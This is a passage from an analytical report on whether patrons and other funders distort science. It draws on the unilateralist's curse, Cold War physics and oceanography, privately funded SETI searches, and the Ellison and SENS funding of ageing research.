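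Lewars is wrong to claim that none of the remedies in the original paper gives the decision to one person. Bostrom and colleagues say that letting one arbitrary member of the group decide, such as the tallest, would lift the curse. They find this rule unattractive partly because it gives no protection against that person's errors and biases, which is close to Lewars's argument about blind spots.

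### What the independence assumption hides

Real funders read the same papers, hire from the same places and ask one another for advice. Suppose that five funders share a single judgement on half of all proposals and judge the rest independently. They would let the harmful project through 25 per cent of the time, down from 41 per cent if they always judged independently, but they would all reject the good one 27 per cent of the time, up from 3 per cent. Shared opinions therefore reduce the curse, but also much of the benefit of having five funders.

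This weakens Lewars's other reply to the curse, that a handful of funders who confer are barely unilateralists. If they mainly exchange verdicts, they will talk one another out of good projects as well as harmful ones. Exchanging evidence is better because it can improve everyone's estimates. Funders could also judge separately and allow for the curse by requiring a wider margin of estimated benefit. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, the right margin is 0.54 standard deviations of the error in each estimate with two funders and one standard deviation with four.

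Careful review inside each foundation can reduce both kinds of mistake. Sah and Stiglitz show that several separate units, each with its own layers of approval, can outperform a single decision maker. One reviewer would approve the harmful project 10 per cent of the time and reject the good one 50 per cent of the time. If five funders each required two independent reviewers to approve a project, at least one funder would back the harmful project 5 per cent of the time, and all five would reject the good one 24 per cent of the time. But this takes up to ten competent reviewers, and Lewars concedes that experienced grantmakers are already scarce.

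The calculations also take the list of proposals as given. Some people never submit an idea because they expect the sole funder to refuse it, so a 50 per cent rejection rate would understate how many good ideas go unfunded. Presumably some harmful ideas are never submitted for the same reason.

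## The view that the patron is not the main cause

The third view gives more weight to a field's goal, its members and their relations with scientists in neighbouring fields than to who pays, which defenders and critics of patrons both assume matters a great deal. A donor cannot rescue a field whose goal is impossible, and a field with a sound subject and open, self-critical members can probably survive even a donor with strange ideas.

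American gravity research survived several patrons who were interested in antigravity. In the early 1950s few physicists worked on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Some of the private money for it came from wealthy people whom Physics Today's *Einsteinian ebbs and flows* describes as unhealthily obsessed with antigravity. One of them, the businessman Roger Babson, paid for an annual essay competition. According to the Gravity Research Foundation, which runs it, Babson came to accept that anyone who fully understood gravity would also understand its uses. The competition has therefore long accepted essays on gravitation in general, and gravitation is now a lively part of theoretical physics.

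Historians have nicknamed two explanations of this revival. In the "sugar daddy" version, it happened because the physicist John Wheeler had access to military and industrial money. In the "sleeping beauty" version, Wheeler was drawn to a beautiful theory that others had neglected. The third view favours the sleeping beauty, but there was plenty of money too. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) describes how the group around Dicke, a physicist at Princeton, pursued speculative ideas with military funding and often told the agencies only afterwards what it had done. For one gravity experiment, the director of Lincoln Laboratory telephoned an Air Force general and got $500,000 for a new transmitter. Physicists with such contacts didn't need to please Babson. The case is good evidence that a sound field can survive an odd donor, but not that it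 could have done so without other funders.

### Distrust can come before the donor

Fields often turn to patrons because public funders already distrust or neglect them. Rickles's *Institute of Field Physics, Inc* reproduces a letter of December 1955 in which Wheeler wrote that physicists neglected general relativity partly because it was very hard, and partly because federal agencies mostly offered short contracts in fields with more immediate uses in defence. Anyone who later noticed private donors paying for the subject could easily have concluded that their patronage had made it unfashionable, when the neglect came first.

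This selection problem can create a large difference between privately and publicly funded fields even if patrons do no harm. Suppose that 80 of 100 young fields are respectable and 20 are distrusted, and that patrons do not change any field's reputation. Public agencies fund 90 per cent of the respectable fields and 10 per cent of the distrusted ones, and patrons fund the rest. Patrons would then fund 26 fields, of which 18 (69 per cent) are distrusted, while the agencies would fund 74, of which two (3 per cent) are distrusted.

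Within a field, a donor who can choose among laboratories will tend to pick the most promising, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute did, and the money will then seem to have achieved more than it did. Comparisons between groups in the same field therefore probably overstate the effect of patrons, while comparisons between fields probably understate it.

Dates can sometimes rule out a patron as the cause. The *New York Times* editorial that mocked Goddard appeared in January 1920, ten years before the Guggenheim money, so the Guggenheims cannot have caused the ridicule. The Smithsonian, an earlier backer, did contribute to it. Launius and Coopersmith report that hundreds of newspaper articles followed Goddard's cautious, academic Smithsonian paper and especially the press release that went with it. The editorial also asked why the Smithsonian was supporting such work. Goddard's reputation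 therefore suffered partly because of how the Smithsonian publicised his research.

### Other funders steer research too

Critics who blame patrons in particular need to show that rich donors steer research more than other funders do. Government funders can also steer it heavily, as the United States Navy seems to have done. After 1945 the Navy paid for much of American oceanography because it wanted to communicate under water and find submarines, and sound travels differently as the temperature and saltiness of the sea change. *L'océan sous surveillance* (Jouvenet 2022) summarises the historian Naomi Oreskes's argument in *Science on a Mission* (2021) that this money greatly increased what oceanographers could do but narrowed the range of questions they worked on. Oreskes thinks they could have made climate change a central subject at any time from the 1950s to the 1970s.

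Watkins and Ohnesorge, in *Science on a Mission*, a review with the same title as the book, sorted Oreskes's cases into six ways in which a dominant funder can influence a science:

- which questions scientists pursue;
- how they think about the thing they study;
- who may see the data;
- which instruments get built;
- which policies scientists promote;
- how scientists later describe their own motives.

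None of these requires a private donor. The last is difficult for historians, because scientists who have persuaded themselves that they chose freely will say so in interviews and memoirs.

Melbourne Briscoe, an oceanographer who later funded research at the Office of Naval Research, rejects most of this. Briscoe says the office looked for the best scientists and let them choose their topics. In the early 1970s Briscoe and colleagues found an office document giving military reasons for their work that they had never proposed or discussed. Officials had invented the reasons so they could fund the work the scientists wanted to do. Oreskes points out that the Navy refused a 1965 proposal to use the research submarine Alvin to look for giant squid. Briscoe answers that no funder can pay for everything.

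Briscoe was defending a former employer, but the answer about the squid is fair. Oreskes notes that historians of patronage have rarely been willing to claim that it caused scientists to work in particular ways. Her evidence on secrecy is stronger. The Navy classified maps of the sea floor in the 1950s and 1960s, which kept oceanographers from discussing them with the geologists best able to interpret them. Oreskes argues that this delayed the theory of plate tectonics. Briscoe treats classification as separate from funding, but the scientists could hardly have separated the two, since they had gathered the data with the Navy's help and had to follow its rules.

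Customers and members can also steer research. Watkins and Ohnesorge point to drug companies, which often deliberately leave trial results unpublished. A dietary supplement company has a reason to prefer studies of things it could sell. A cryonics organisation that depends on membership fees has a reason to avoid experiments that might show its methods do not work, because its members have staked their hopes on those methods. Organisations may resist these incentives, but replacing a patron with thousands of paying members would not remove the pressure on a field to please its funders.

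### Forman and Kevles on military money

The best-known dispute about whether funders redirect a science concerns American physics after 1945. In a 1987 article, the historian Paul Forman argued that military money had changed the discipline. In his account, physicists who had wanted to understand the laws of nature increasingly pursued technical feats and devices, and were less free than they believed.

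American physicists depended heavily on defence money, according to figures from Forman that Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics, repeats in a lecture at MIT. In the 15 years from the eve of the Second World War, American funding for basic research in physics grew 25-fold. Defence-related agencies supplied 96 per cent of it in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954, although Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation in between. These agencies included the Atomic Energy Commission, which was officially civilian but was responsible for nuclear weapons.

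Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, replied in 1990 that physicists had kept control of their intellectual programme. His working paper *Cold war and hot physics* describes a science that flourished and diversified under defence money. Electronics grew, but so did particle physics, which had little to do with weapons. In *The Crisis of Contemporary Science* (1995), he adds that the Defense Department listened to leading academic scientists about what was worth studying.

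Forman's claim looks too strong in light of most later research. In *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), the historian Joan Lisa Bromberg examined quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields that supporters of the distortion thesis cite most often. She found that individual physicists worked on military devices and fundamental questions at the same time, and that each kind of work helped the other. Her main example is one physicist, Marlan Scully, so the study is stronger evidence that physicists could combine the two than of how the whole discipline divided its time.

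Colleagues could also be a bigger obstacle than funders. *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory* covers the first experimental tests of Bell's theorem, between 1965 and 1982. The theorem concerns what quantum mechanics implies about reality, and physicists who cared about such questions had to fight a widespread belief that the founders of quantum mechanics had already settled them. In this case the field's own members narrowed its agenda, although defence money may have done little to discourage them.

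Heyck and Kaiser (2010) surveyed the wider literature in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War* and concluded that the source and scale of the money did not determine what researchers found. One military-funded study of Soviet refugees reported that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. This is good evidence that funders did not dictate researchers' findings, but Forman's main complaint was about funders' influence on which questions researchers asked.

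Forman and Kevles can both be largely right, because a subject can lose its share of a growing budget and still gain money. Suppose fundamental questions had fallen from 80 to 20 per cent of spending on basic physics. With 25 times as much money overall, they would still have received more than six times as much as before. Physics would have changed direction, as Forman argues, while doing more of everything, as Kevles argues. In a small field with a fixed budget, however, any money one programme gains must come from another.

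Kevles also concedes that putting national security first and giving scientists wide latitude were both political decisions, which politicians could reverse. Physicists had chosen their own questions for decades, but only while the government had its own reasons for letting them. After the Cold War, politicians reversed both decisions. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, in October 1993, and one senator said he would have kept paying for it if the country had still faced a rival like the Soviet Union.

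### Three comparisons

Researchers cannot assign patrons to fields at random, so they rely on comparisons that hold some things constant. In rocketry, they can compare two recipients of the same patron's money, because the Guggenheims supported both Goddard and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). If the two behaved differently, the patron's identity could not be the whole explanation. But a lone inventor and a university differ in many ways. A university has students who need publishable results, for example, and the Guggenheims may have attached different conditions to each grant.

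Another approach is to compare different funders of the same field. Ageing research suits this best, because the National Institute on Aging and Ellison's foundation funded it at the same time. But funders may divide the work between them. Briscoe recalls that in the 1950s the National Science Foundation decided not to fund anything the Office of Naval Research was funding. If Ellison's foundation looked for work the institute left out, their grants would differ even if neither funder had much influence on the field.

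NASA funded SETI first, followed mostly by private donors. Computers and telescopes improved greatly over the same period, and the donors inherited a search that NASA had designed, so a narrow programme after 1993 could be partly due to NASA. Nuclear physics shows that a change of funder need not change the science much. Physics Today's *Cold War science* describes a privately funded programme at the University of Michigan, launched in 1948 for research on peaceful uses of the atom. One of its successes was Donald Glaser's bubble chamber, a particle detector that was just as useful to federally funded physicists.

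The third comparison is between the same group's work before and after a donor arrives or leaves. Examples include Goddard's work before and after 1930 and the ageing laboratories that lost Ellison's support after 2013. This is almost the only comparison available for cryonics, which has had no large public funder to compare with its patrons. Its public reputation dates from the 1960s, before Kent and Faloon began supporting it in the 1980s.

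Other things may change at the same time as the funder. Donors often arrive when work is already going well, as the Guggenheims did with Goddard, so later progress might have happened without them. Also, a group that carries on as before after its donor leaves may still be showing the donor's influence. When the Navy changed its funding policy in the 1970s, oceanographers had to find new purposes for their work. One later project aimed to track climate change by measuring the sea's temperature with sound, using equipment built for detecting submarines. Environmentalists objected that the noise could harm marine animals. According to Jouvenet, a California court ruled against the oceanographers, and Oreskes thinks they handled the objections badly because they had absorbed the military's values.

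Azoulay and colleagues compared hundreds of scientists in their study of the Howard Hughes institute. This report has only four fields to compare, and some of them have only one or two important groups. No single comparison will be decisive, but the comparisons have different weaknesses, so a pattern that appeared in all of them would be hard to dismiss.

### What would refute each view

A patron who paid for a field's first laboratory did not necessarily make the field possible. Other funders may have been ready to pay for similar work within a few years, or public agencies may have cut their own support by about as much as the patron gave, so that total spending hardly rose. Such cuts are most likely to have happened in ageing research, which already had public money.

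The critics would be wrong if groups that depended on one patron did about as well as similar groups with several funders at studying many questions, publishing openly, keeping a good reputation and coping when a funder left. They could be right about some of these outcomes and wrong about others. A fault that existed before the patron arrived would support the critics only if it then got worse, or lasted longer than it did in similar groups.

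The view that the patron is not the main cause is the easiest to defend against contrary evidence, because after any failure its defenders can say that the goal was hopeless or the people were difficult. A fair test has to judge the goal and the people on what was known before the outcome. It would then refute the view if a group changed course when its funder changed, while its goal and leading members stayed the same. It would also weaken the view if very different groups all developed the same fault after accepting one patron's money, and similar groups without that patron did not.

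Some cases will have two causes. A secretive scientist may stay secretive because the patron never asks for publications. The scientist's character would then be only part of the explanation, since a patron who insisted on publications might have got them.

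## Did donors narrow the search for extraterrestrial intelligence?

Most of the money that patrons have given to SETI since 1993 has gone to radio searches. But NASA had chosen radio before the donors arrived, and the few federal grants since then have also gone to radio. The donors seem to have continued an existing focus on radio, which is a milder fault than creating it. The criticism is fairest for Yuri Milner, whose $100 million could easily have paid for some cheap methods that almost nobody was funding.

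### How the searches work

A targeted radio search examines nearby stars one at a time. Software splits the radio waves collected by the telescope into channels only about 1 hertz wide and looks for any that stand out. Natural sources spread their power over a wider band, so such a narrow signal from space would have to be artificial. Gajjar, Siemion and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that these signals also take relatively little energy to send and travel easily between the stars.

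The Earth and any alien transmitter would be moving, so the signal would slowly drift in frequency, and the software has to test many rates of drift. Astronomers must then rule out human transmitters, which constantly produce narrow signals. They can point the telescope away from the star and back, because a signal that remains when it points elsewhere must be local. They can also check the signal with a second telescope hundreds of miles away.

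A sky survey covers the whole sky but spends less time on each part, so it detects only stronger transmitters. The report of a workshop that NASA (2018) held in Houston gives a common way of scoring radio searches:

Δν × Ω × φ^(−3/2),

where Δν is the range of frequencies covered, Ω is the area of sky and φ is the weakest signal the search can detect. If one search can detect signals 100 times weaker than another, it can find the same transmitter 10 times further away, and so covers 1,000 times as much space in each direction. The less sensitive search would need 1,000 times as much sky to get the same score. Gajjar and colleagues want both kinds, because nobody knows how powerful alien transmitters would be. A targeted search does better if they are common and weak, and a sky survey if they are rare and powerful.

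Laser searches use optical telescopes. Some look for flashes lasting a few billionths of a second, and others for a single sharp line in a star's spectrum.

Waste-heat searches require fewer guesses about what aliens would choose to send. Any civilisation that uses energy must give off heat, and one that captured much of its star's light would make the star look unusually bright in the infrared. In the workshop report's approximation, the brightening grows with the cube of the ratio between the star's temperature and that of the waste heat. For a star at 4,500 kelvin and waste heat at 300 kelvin, the cube is more than 3,000, so capturing even a small share of the light should cause a conspicuous brightening, but dust around a star has much the same effect.

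Some researchers search for alien artefacts, such as probes orbiting the Sun or structures on the Moon, Mars and other bodies. They can often use images that space agencies took for other reasons.

### What the first gifts bought

NASA's programme began in October 1992 with a targeted search at Arecibo, the giant radio telescope in Puerto Rico, and a sky survey from Goldstone in California. *SETI Is Still Alive* (Tarter, 1994) reported that both were still expanding their frequency coverage when Congress ended the funding, one year into a ten-year plan. The SETI Institute, a non-profit in California, then raised private funds to complete the targeted search, which it renamed Project Phoenix.

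Barney Oliver, a former head of research at Hewlett-Packard and later a senior manager of NASA's SETI programme, led the fundraising. According to Reason's *E.T., Phone Earth*, the Institute raised $4.4 million within three months, of the $7.3 million it needed to stay on schedule until mid-1995. Gifts of around a million dollars came from William Hewlett and David Packard, Oliver's former employers, and from Gordon Moore of Intel and Paul Allen of Microsoft.

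Phoenix observed at frequencies from 1.2 to 3 gigahertz from February 1995 to March 2004, using telescopes in Australia, West Virginia and Puerto Rico. *High-Resolution Microwave Survey to Project Phoenix* (Backus, 2010) reports nearly 800 stars and 11,136 hours of observation. The search detected more than a million signals, all from human technology. The SETI Institute compares the weakest transmitters the search could have found to military airport radars.

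Oliver died in 1995 and left the Institute a large bequest. His legacy there includes an endowed chair in SETI research. In 2019 its holder, the radio astronomer Andrew Siemion, was also directing Milner's programme.

Paul Allen's largest gift paid for a telescope, the Allen Telescope Array in northern California. He agreed in 2001 to fund its first stage. The Institute wanted the array so that it would no longer depend on borrowed telescope time. SpaceDaily described a plan for 350 dishes, each 20 feet across, working together as one large telescope by 2005, but the Institute and its partners built 42. Small dishes cover a wide area of sky, and electronics can combine their signals to examine several stars in that area at once. The University of California, Berkeley, ran the array, and some of its astronomers valued it mainly for ordinary radio astronomy. Franklin Antonio's bequest now pays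 for much of the array's refurbishment and operation, so part of a more recent large gift has also gone to radio.

### Breakthrough Listen's first decade

Milner announced Breakthrough Listen in July 2015. The original plan covered a million nearby stars, 100 nearby galaxies and the centre and plane of our own galaxy. It combined radio searches at Green Bank in West Virginia and Parkes in Australia with a laser search at the Lick Observatory in California. The laser search began in December 2015.

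In their account of Breakthrough Listen's first decade, MacMahon and Czech, who work on the programme, list ten main facilities, of which seven are radio telescopes or arrays and three are optical. One of the optical facilities, VERITAS in Arizona, normally detects flashes caused by gamma rays, but Breakthrough Listen used 30 hours of new observations and 110 hours of old ones to look for laser pulses. The programme also drew up a catalogue containing one of every known kind of astronomical object, in case aliens lived somewhere researchers would not think to look. The targets were varied, but the researchers examined most of them by radio.

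The early surveys at Green Bank and Parkes covered 692 stars and then 1,327. Since mid-2022 an automated system has analysed signals from MeerKAT, an array of 64 dishes in South Africa, while other astronomers use the array. The system can examine 64 positions at a time, chosen from a list of about 32 million stars. It has made more than 1.2 million usable observations, adding about 29,000 stars a month.

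None of this has found aliens. The most promising candidate was a narrow, drifting signal that appeared in Parkes data when the telescope was pointing at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. It was the first signal to pass every test the team had. The team then devised stricter tests, observed the star again and looked for similar signals elsewhere in the data. It found some that had appeared when the telescope was pointing in other directions, and concluded that the source was human. The programme now uses the stricter tests as standard. Rejecting the signal is good evidence of rigour, since an announcement of aliens would have brought Milner's programme enormous attention.

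Breakthrough Listen also publishes its data. By March 2026 its systems held about 31 petabytes (31 million gigabytes), and researchers have searched old Green Bank observations again with machine-learning methods developed after the observations were made. But outsiders cannot recheck everything, because most of the original recordings from the early Green Bank surveys were deleted after being reduced to a more compact form. Keeping them would have taken far too much storage.

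The programme's bibliography lists more than 200 papers, but MacMahon and Czech don't say how many people it has trained. Gajjar and colleagues, who worked on the programme, wrote in 2019 that many students who wanted careers in SETI could not have them without federal support. Wright blames this partly on private funding, because much of the work took place outside universities and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which expects its grants to support training. Of the five American doctorates Wright counted, four came from one Harvard group, which eventually built an observatory for laser searches, and the fifth was Siemion's, from Berkeley. Donors could have paid for fellowships, so the shortage of trained people seems to result partly from how they chose to give.

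### Radio and the neglected methods

The ideas of searching for radio signals, laser signals, waste heat and artefacts are about equally old, but Wright's 2019 review found that the three largest gifts, from Oliver's estate, Allen and Milner, had gone mostly to radio searches. Laser searches had received smaller sums, including decades of support from the Planetary Society, a membership organisation. The Templeton Foundation had paid for some work on waste heat, and searches for artefacts in the solar system had received almost nothing.

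NASA's workshop report similarly describes a thin literature on actual searches, dominated by a few mature methods with modest private funding. Wright co-edited that report too, so it is only weak confirmation. He has also studied waste heat, which gives him a stake in the complaint. But the 126 people who endorsed the 2019 review included Siemion and Pete Worden of Milner's foundation, who would have had good reason to object if it had misdescribed where the money went.

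Published papers don't record all the SETI research that was done, because for several decades few journals would accept it and people who found nothing often didn't write it up. But the unpublished work is unlikely to include a large programme of artefact searches. The workshop report named only one set of searches for objects orbiting in the solar system, which had ruled out fairly reflective objects larger than about 1 to 10 metres at certain stable points near the Earth and Moon.

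The neglected methods were often cheap, and some needed no new telescope. The physicist Richard Carrigan searched data from an infrared satellite launched in 1983 for stars surrounded by energy-collecting structures, and published the results in 2009. The workshop report gives this as an example of research that people did in their spare time. A group used existing infrared surveys to look for waste heat from 100,000 galaxies, and found none that gave off more than 85 per cent of its starlight in this form.

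Milner could have paid for more of this at little cost to the radio programme. Wright estimates that $260,000 a year pays for one or two full-time researchers, including overheads, so one per cent of Milner's pledge would have supported them for almost four years. MacMahon and Czech list no infrared telescope or search of planetary images, although their paper is about instruments and may leave out small studies of existing data. The programme did point radio telescopes at 3I/ATLAS, an object from outside the solar system, but they would have detected an alien probe only if it was transmitting.

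Radio still deserved a large share. A narrowband radio signal would be strong evidence of technology, whereas an infrared glow usually turns out to be dust. People already know how to send detectable radio signals, but building a structure around a star is far beyond them. Artefact searches are also associated with credulous claims about ruins on the Moon and Mars, which would make a cautious scientist reluctant to propose one. A well-informed public agency might also have accepted these reasons.

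Radio searches also have a long way to go. Two estimates in the workshop report put the fraction of possible radio signals that astronomers had looked for at about 10⁻²² and 10⁻¹⁸. The fraction depends on the range of signal strengths, frequencies, directions and times one includes, but it is tiny on any reasonable definition. I think it is still better to give a few per cent of the money to other methods, although a defender of the donors could argue that it makes no sense to start new searches when the best one has barely begun. Nobody knows which kind of sign is most common, and a first careful look at an unexplored possibility may be worth more than a slightly longer radio search.

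### NASA's plan and the donors' choices

Phoenix is a poor example of donors narrowing a field, because its equipment, staff and plan came from NASA. The Institute took NASA's detectors on long-term loan and doubled the size of the system. According to SpaceDaily, Phoenix began observing only a month later than NASA had planned. Its use of a second telescope also came from NASA's experience in 1992, when the first observations ran into severe interference.

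The people were also largely the same. Backus says the Institute's scientists and engineers had formed the core of NASA's targeted-search team. Sankaran (1994), in *Private Money Keeps Hunt For E.T.'s Alive*, reported that John Billingham, NASA's head of SETI, had joined them. The Institute owed its existence partly to NASA's programme. Oliver had paid for a study of how to use NASA's money better, because universities were adding overheads of 100 per cent to their contracts. The study concluded that an independent institute could charge about 20 per cent.

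The donors continued only half of the programme. NASA had intended its sky survey to cover frequencies from 1 to 10 gigahertz over about six years, according to Klein's *NASA SETI Microwave Observing Project*. Phoenix covered a much narrower band and only a few hundred stars. But Phoenix raised about $27 million over eleven years, or $2.5 million a year, a fifth of the $12.3 million annual budget that Congress had cut, and could not have afforded both searches. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had been running the sky survey, so the Institute continued the part its own staff knew. There is no sign that Packard or the other donors asked it to make that choice.

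Phoenix's four large donors probably did not form their opinions independently, because Oliver had helped recruit them for a single search and two were his former employers. Oliver's career also makes it hard to separate the donors' influence from NASA's. In 1971 he co-directed the NASA study that became the basis for much of later radio SETI, so when his estate paid for more of this work, it was continuing a public plan he had helped write.

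The Institute had more choice with the Allen array, because it was building a new telescope instead of finishing an old search. But John Dreher, the system scientist for Phoenix, still managed the array's construction, and the array used detection systems developed for Phoenix. Once the Institute had built an array of radio dishes, it had a strong reason to keep doing radio searches. One proposal for finding artefacts even involved using the array to look for unexplained radio signals inside the solar system.

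NASA's influence explains less about Breakthrough Listen, which began 22 years after the cancellation with new money and new equipment. MacMahon and Czech trace its approach to Berkeley's earlier radio projects, which had been sharing other astronomers' telescopes since 1979. Milner chose an established group, which mostly extended its existing work. A patron who gives most of the money to one team can narrow a field in this way without expressing any preference about methods.

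Federal funders were no more adventurous. Wright's list of federal grants allows a direct comparison:

| Method | Private money by 2019 | Federal grants for searches, 1993–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Most of the three largest gifts | All nine grants, $4.7 million |
| Lasers | Part of Milner's programme; smaller gifts, including the Planetary Society's | None |
| Waste heat | Small grants, including Templeton's | None |
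| Artefacts in the solar system | Essentially none | None |

Nine grants are a small sample, and some probably went to teams that donors also supported. Still, they are some evidence against the view that public money would have made SETI broader, since private donors funded two methods that federal agencies did not fund at all. This may change. In early 2019 NASA invited proposals for technosignature research under two grant programmes, and one of them could broaden the field because it excluded radio searches, the main method in SETI.

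### Buying time on public telescopes

Milner's money affected astronomers outside SETI too. Under five-year agreements, Breakthrough Listen agreed to pay $2 million a year for about a fifth of the observing time at Green Bank and took a quarter of the time at Parkes. Astronomers usually compete for time on these public telescopes through peer review. The Space Review's *A funding breakthrough for SETI* called the deal a lifeline because both telescopes faced cuts in government funding. The NSF, which owned Green Bank, had already listed it among facilities it might stop supporting.

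Robert Kerr, the director of Arecibo, feared that private money for SETI would reduce the observatory's public funding. In Scientific American's *Search for Alien Life Ignites Battle over Giant Telescope*, he said that Breakthrough had offered Arecibo a similar contract, but that the NSF would treat the deal as part of its plan to withdraw. The observatory would lose about $4 million a year from the NSF in exchange for private money that did not cover basic costs such as electricity. Kerr also feared that if Arecibo sold time for searches that had not been peer reviewed, the NSF could say that the telescope no longer did mainstream astronomy and use this to justify leaving.

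James Ulvestad, who ran the NSF's astronomy division, disputed this account. He said the agency had no rule that a dollar from a new partner meant a dollar less from the NSF, and that it had not yet seen the details of the proposal. But he also asked whether the NSF should pay the same amount for a telescope that spent less time on research open to all astronomers. That is a reasonable question for a public funder, but it means that a patron who buys time on a public telescope may replace some of the government's money instead of adding to it.

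Some had feared that governments would abandon the telescopes that accepted Milner's money, but they did not. In 2026 Green Bank was still an NSF facility, and the Australian government was still funding Parkes. But either government may have given less than it would have without Milner. Arecibo is not among Breakthrough Listen's ten main facilities, and because it collapsed in 2020, we cannot know how the dispute would have ended.

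Since 2023 Breakthrough Listen has mostly avoided the problem by analysing signals while other astronomers observe, as it does at MeerKAT. At the Green Bank price, Milner's entire $10 million a year would have paid for only one telescope working full-time. Sharing also takes no observing time from other researchers. The disadvantage, according to NASA's workshop report, is that the main observer decides where the telescope points and for how long, so the SETI team usually cannot look away from a star and back again to rule out interference, or return at once to a promising signal. Arrays such as MeerKAT reduce this difficulty because they can examine several positions at the same time, and the system there saves short recordings of possible signals for later checks.

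## Did donors choose what was studied in ageing research?

Private donors funded ageing research alongside a public agency, the National Institute on Aging (NIA). Larry Ellison let scientists choose what to study, and they mostly chose the kind of biology that the NIA also supported. The donors behind the theorist Aubrey de Grey paid for a plan that most specialists rejected. Those donors had far more influence than Ellison over what their researchers studied, although they had far less money.

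### Ellison's scholars

The Ellison Medical Foundation grew out of a friendship between Ellison and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning molecular biologist at Rockefeller University. Lederberg (1997) recalled in a letter to a possible partner that Ellison had spent a two-week holiday in his laboratory as an assistant to Lederberg's 20-year-old daughter.

Lederberg enclosed a draft prospectus with the letter. The NIA had a budget of over $400 million, he wrote, but its spending on the basic biology of ageing covered only about 12 per cent of the proposals that reviewers judged excellent. He thought these odds had made reviewers averse to risk and led researchers to submit only proposals that nobody could fault. The new foundation would favour established scientists from other fields, and competent proposals that showed "vulnerability to the traditional funding paradigms".

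Lederberg had planned for the Ellison Medical Foundation to commit $40 million over five years. By 2013 it had awarded nearly $430 million, to 600 researchers according to Philanthropy Roundtable. Fight Aging!'s *Ellison Medical Foundation to Cease Funding Aging Research* (2013) quotes the San Francisco Business Times's estimate that "perhaps 80 percent to 90 percent" went to ageing research, or roughly $340 million to $390 million. VentureBeat, relying on the same newspaper, gives the share as 80 per cent. The foundation's other main subject was infectious disease.

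The Ellison Medical Foundation's awards went to people more than to projects. Under its 2004 rules, a Senior Scholar received up to $150,000 a year for up to four years, plus overheads. Applicants needed a strong record but not previous work on ageing. They also had to argue that established sources such as the NIA would not pay for the work, and reviewers gave these arguments close attention. A second award, for promising newer scientists, was by invitation only. According to the foundation's *New Scholar Applications*, reviewers judged nominees on their potential for innovation and leadership as well as their relevance to ageing.

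The reviewers were eminent specialists. The Ellison Medical Foundation's *About the EMF* lists a group of five under the pathologist George Martin. The group included Cynthia Kenyon, who had shown that changing one gene could double a worm's lifespan; Judith Campisi, who studied cells that have stopped dividing; and the biologist Steven Austad.

Most of the scholars worked on yeast, worms, flies and rodents, according to *Conference Report*, Best's account of a 2012 meeting for a supplement seller's magazine. By then the foundation was choosing 50 scholars a year, who shared $40 million over four years. One of them, Dennis Kim, had found that 15-day-old worms had less than 16 per cent of the larval level of a protein that regulates their defences against bacteria. Another, Victoria Belancio, studied "jumping genes", stretches of DNA that move around the genome and may contribute to ageing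 and cancer. One scholar was investigating why naked mole rats live nine times longer than mice, according to VentureBeat. The questions and organisms varied, but nearly all of this work aimed to explain ageing rather than to treat people.

Fight Aging!, a website that wants more research on treatments, complained in 2013 that the foundation had behaved much like an extension of the NIA. The writer favoured such research, but the complaint is plausible because the foundation's executive director, Richard Sprott, had previously run the NIA's programme in the biology of ageing. Sprott (2005), in *Research into the Biology of Aging*, told a session of a White House conference that people could safely ignore the anti-ageing industry's hype and that humans were unlikely to live to 150 any time soon.

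The resemblance is surprising, because the rules told applicants to propose work that the NIA would refuse. One explanation is that the NIA had so little money for basic biology that it was turning down many conventional proposals. Another is that the same small group of specialists decided what counted as good work for both funders. Under either explanation, Ellison's own tastes mattered little. He seems to have narrowed the field very little, but he broadened it less than Lederberg had hoped.

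### De Grey's plan

De Grey, a computer scientist by training who worked in the genetics department at Cambridge, agreed with Lederberg about what was wrong with the field. In *Do You Want to Live Forever?*, a 2005 profile in Technology Review, he blamed slow progress partly on careerism, because risky subjects rarely bring quick promotion. His remedy was a detailed plan he called Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS).

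Most biologists of ageing wanted to learn how the body's ordinary chemistry causes damage, and then to slow it. De Grey proposed to leave that chemistry alone and repair the damage every so often, as a mechanic maintains an old car. He first listed nine kinds of damage and later reduced them to seven:

- the loss of cells that the body does not replace;
- cells that have stopped dividing but will not die;
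- mutations that cause cancer;
- mutations in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy;
- waste that builds up inside cells;
- waste that builds up between them;
- chemical links that stiffen the tissue around them.

Each kind had its own proposed treatment. The first treatments might add only a few years, but patients could then live long enough to receive better ones. De Grey called the point at which treatments improve faster than people age "longevity escape velocity".

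*SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (García-Barranquero and Pérez-González, 2025) compares this plan with the "hallmarks of ageing", the framework that most specialists now use. To count as a hallmark, a process must appear in normal ageing, and ageing must speed up when experimenters worsen the process and slow down when they ease it. The two lists overlap considerably, but the paper finds that supporters of SENS ask for less evidence and tend to blame weak results on lack of funding. People who reason this way can ask a donor for more money after almost any result.

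De Grey's backers also chose projects differently from Ellison's reviewers. The Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey co-founded, and later a separate SENS foundation looked for work that would fill gaps in his plan. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, pledged $3.5 million in 2006, and de Grey later gave about $13 million from an inheritance. The SENS foundation typically spent a few million dollars a year, perhaps a tenth of what Ellison was spending.

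The two programmes had some links. A list of conference grants from the Ellison Medical Foundation includes $5,000 for the main speeches at a congress on SENS that de Grey organised in Cambridge in 2003. The foundation also gave $15,000 that year towards a special publication called "Anti-Aging Medicine: The Hype and Reality".

### Twenty-eight biologists against SENS

In November 2005, 28 specialists published *Science fact and the SENS agenda* (Warner, Anderson and colleagues, 2005) in EMBO Reports. The paper argued that none of de Grey's proposed therapies had ever lengthened the life of any organism. Its lead author, Huber Warner, had run the NIA's programme in the biology of ageing. Times Higher Education's *Do you want to live to be 800?* reported that the critics thought de Grey was seriously harming their field by promoting an agenda that scientific knowledge did not support. De Grey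 replied in the same issue of EMBO Reports, in *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology* (2005), that the subject did not belong to biologists of ageing alone.

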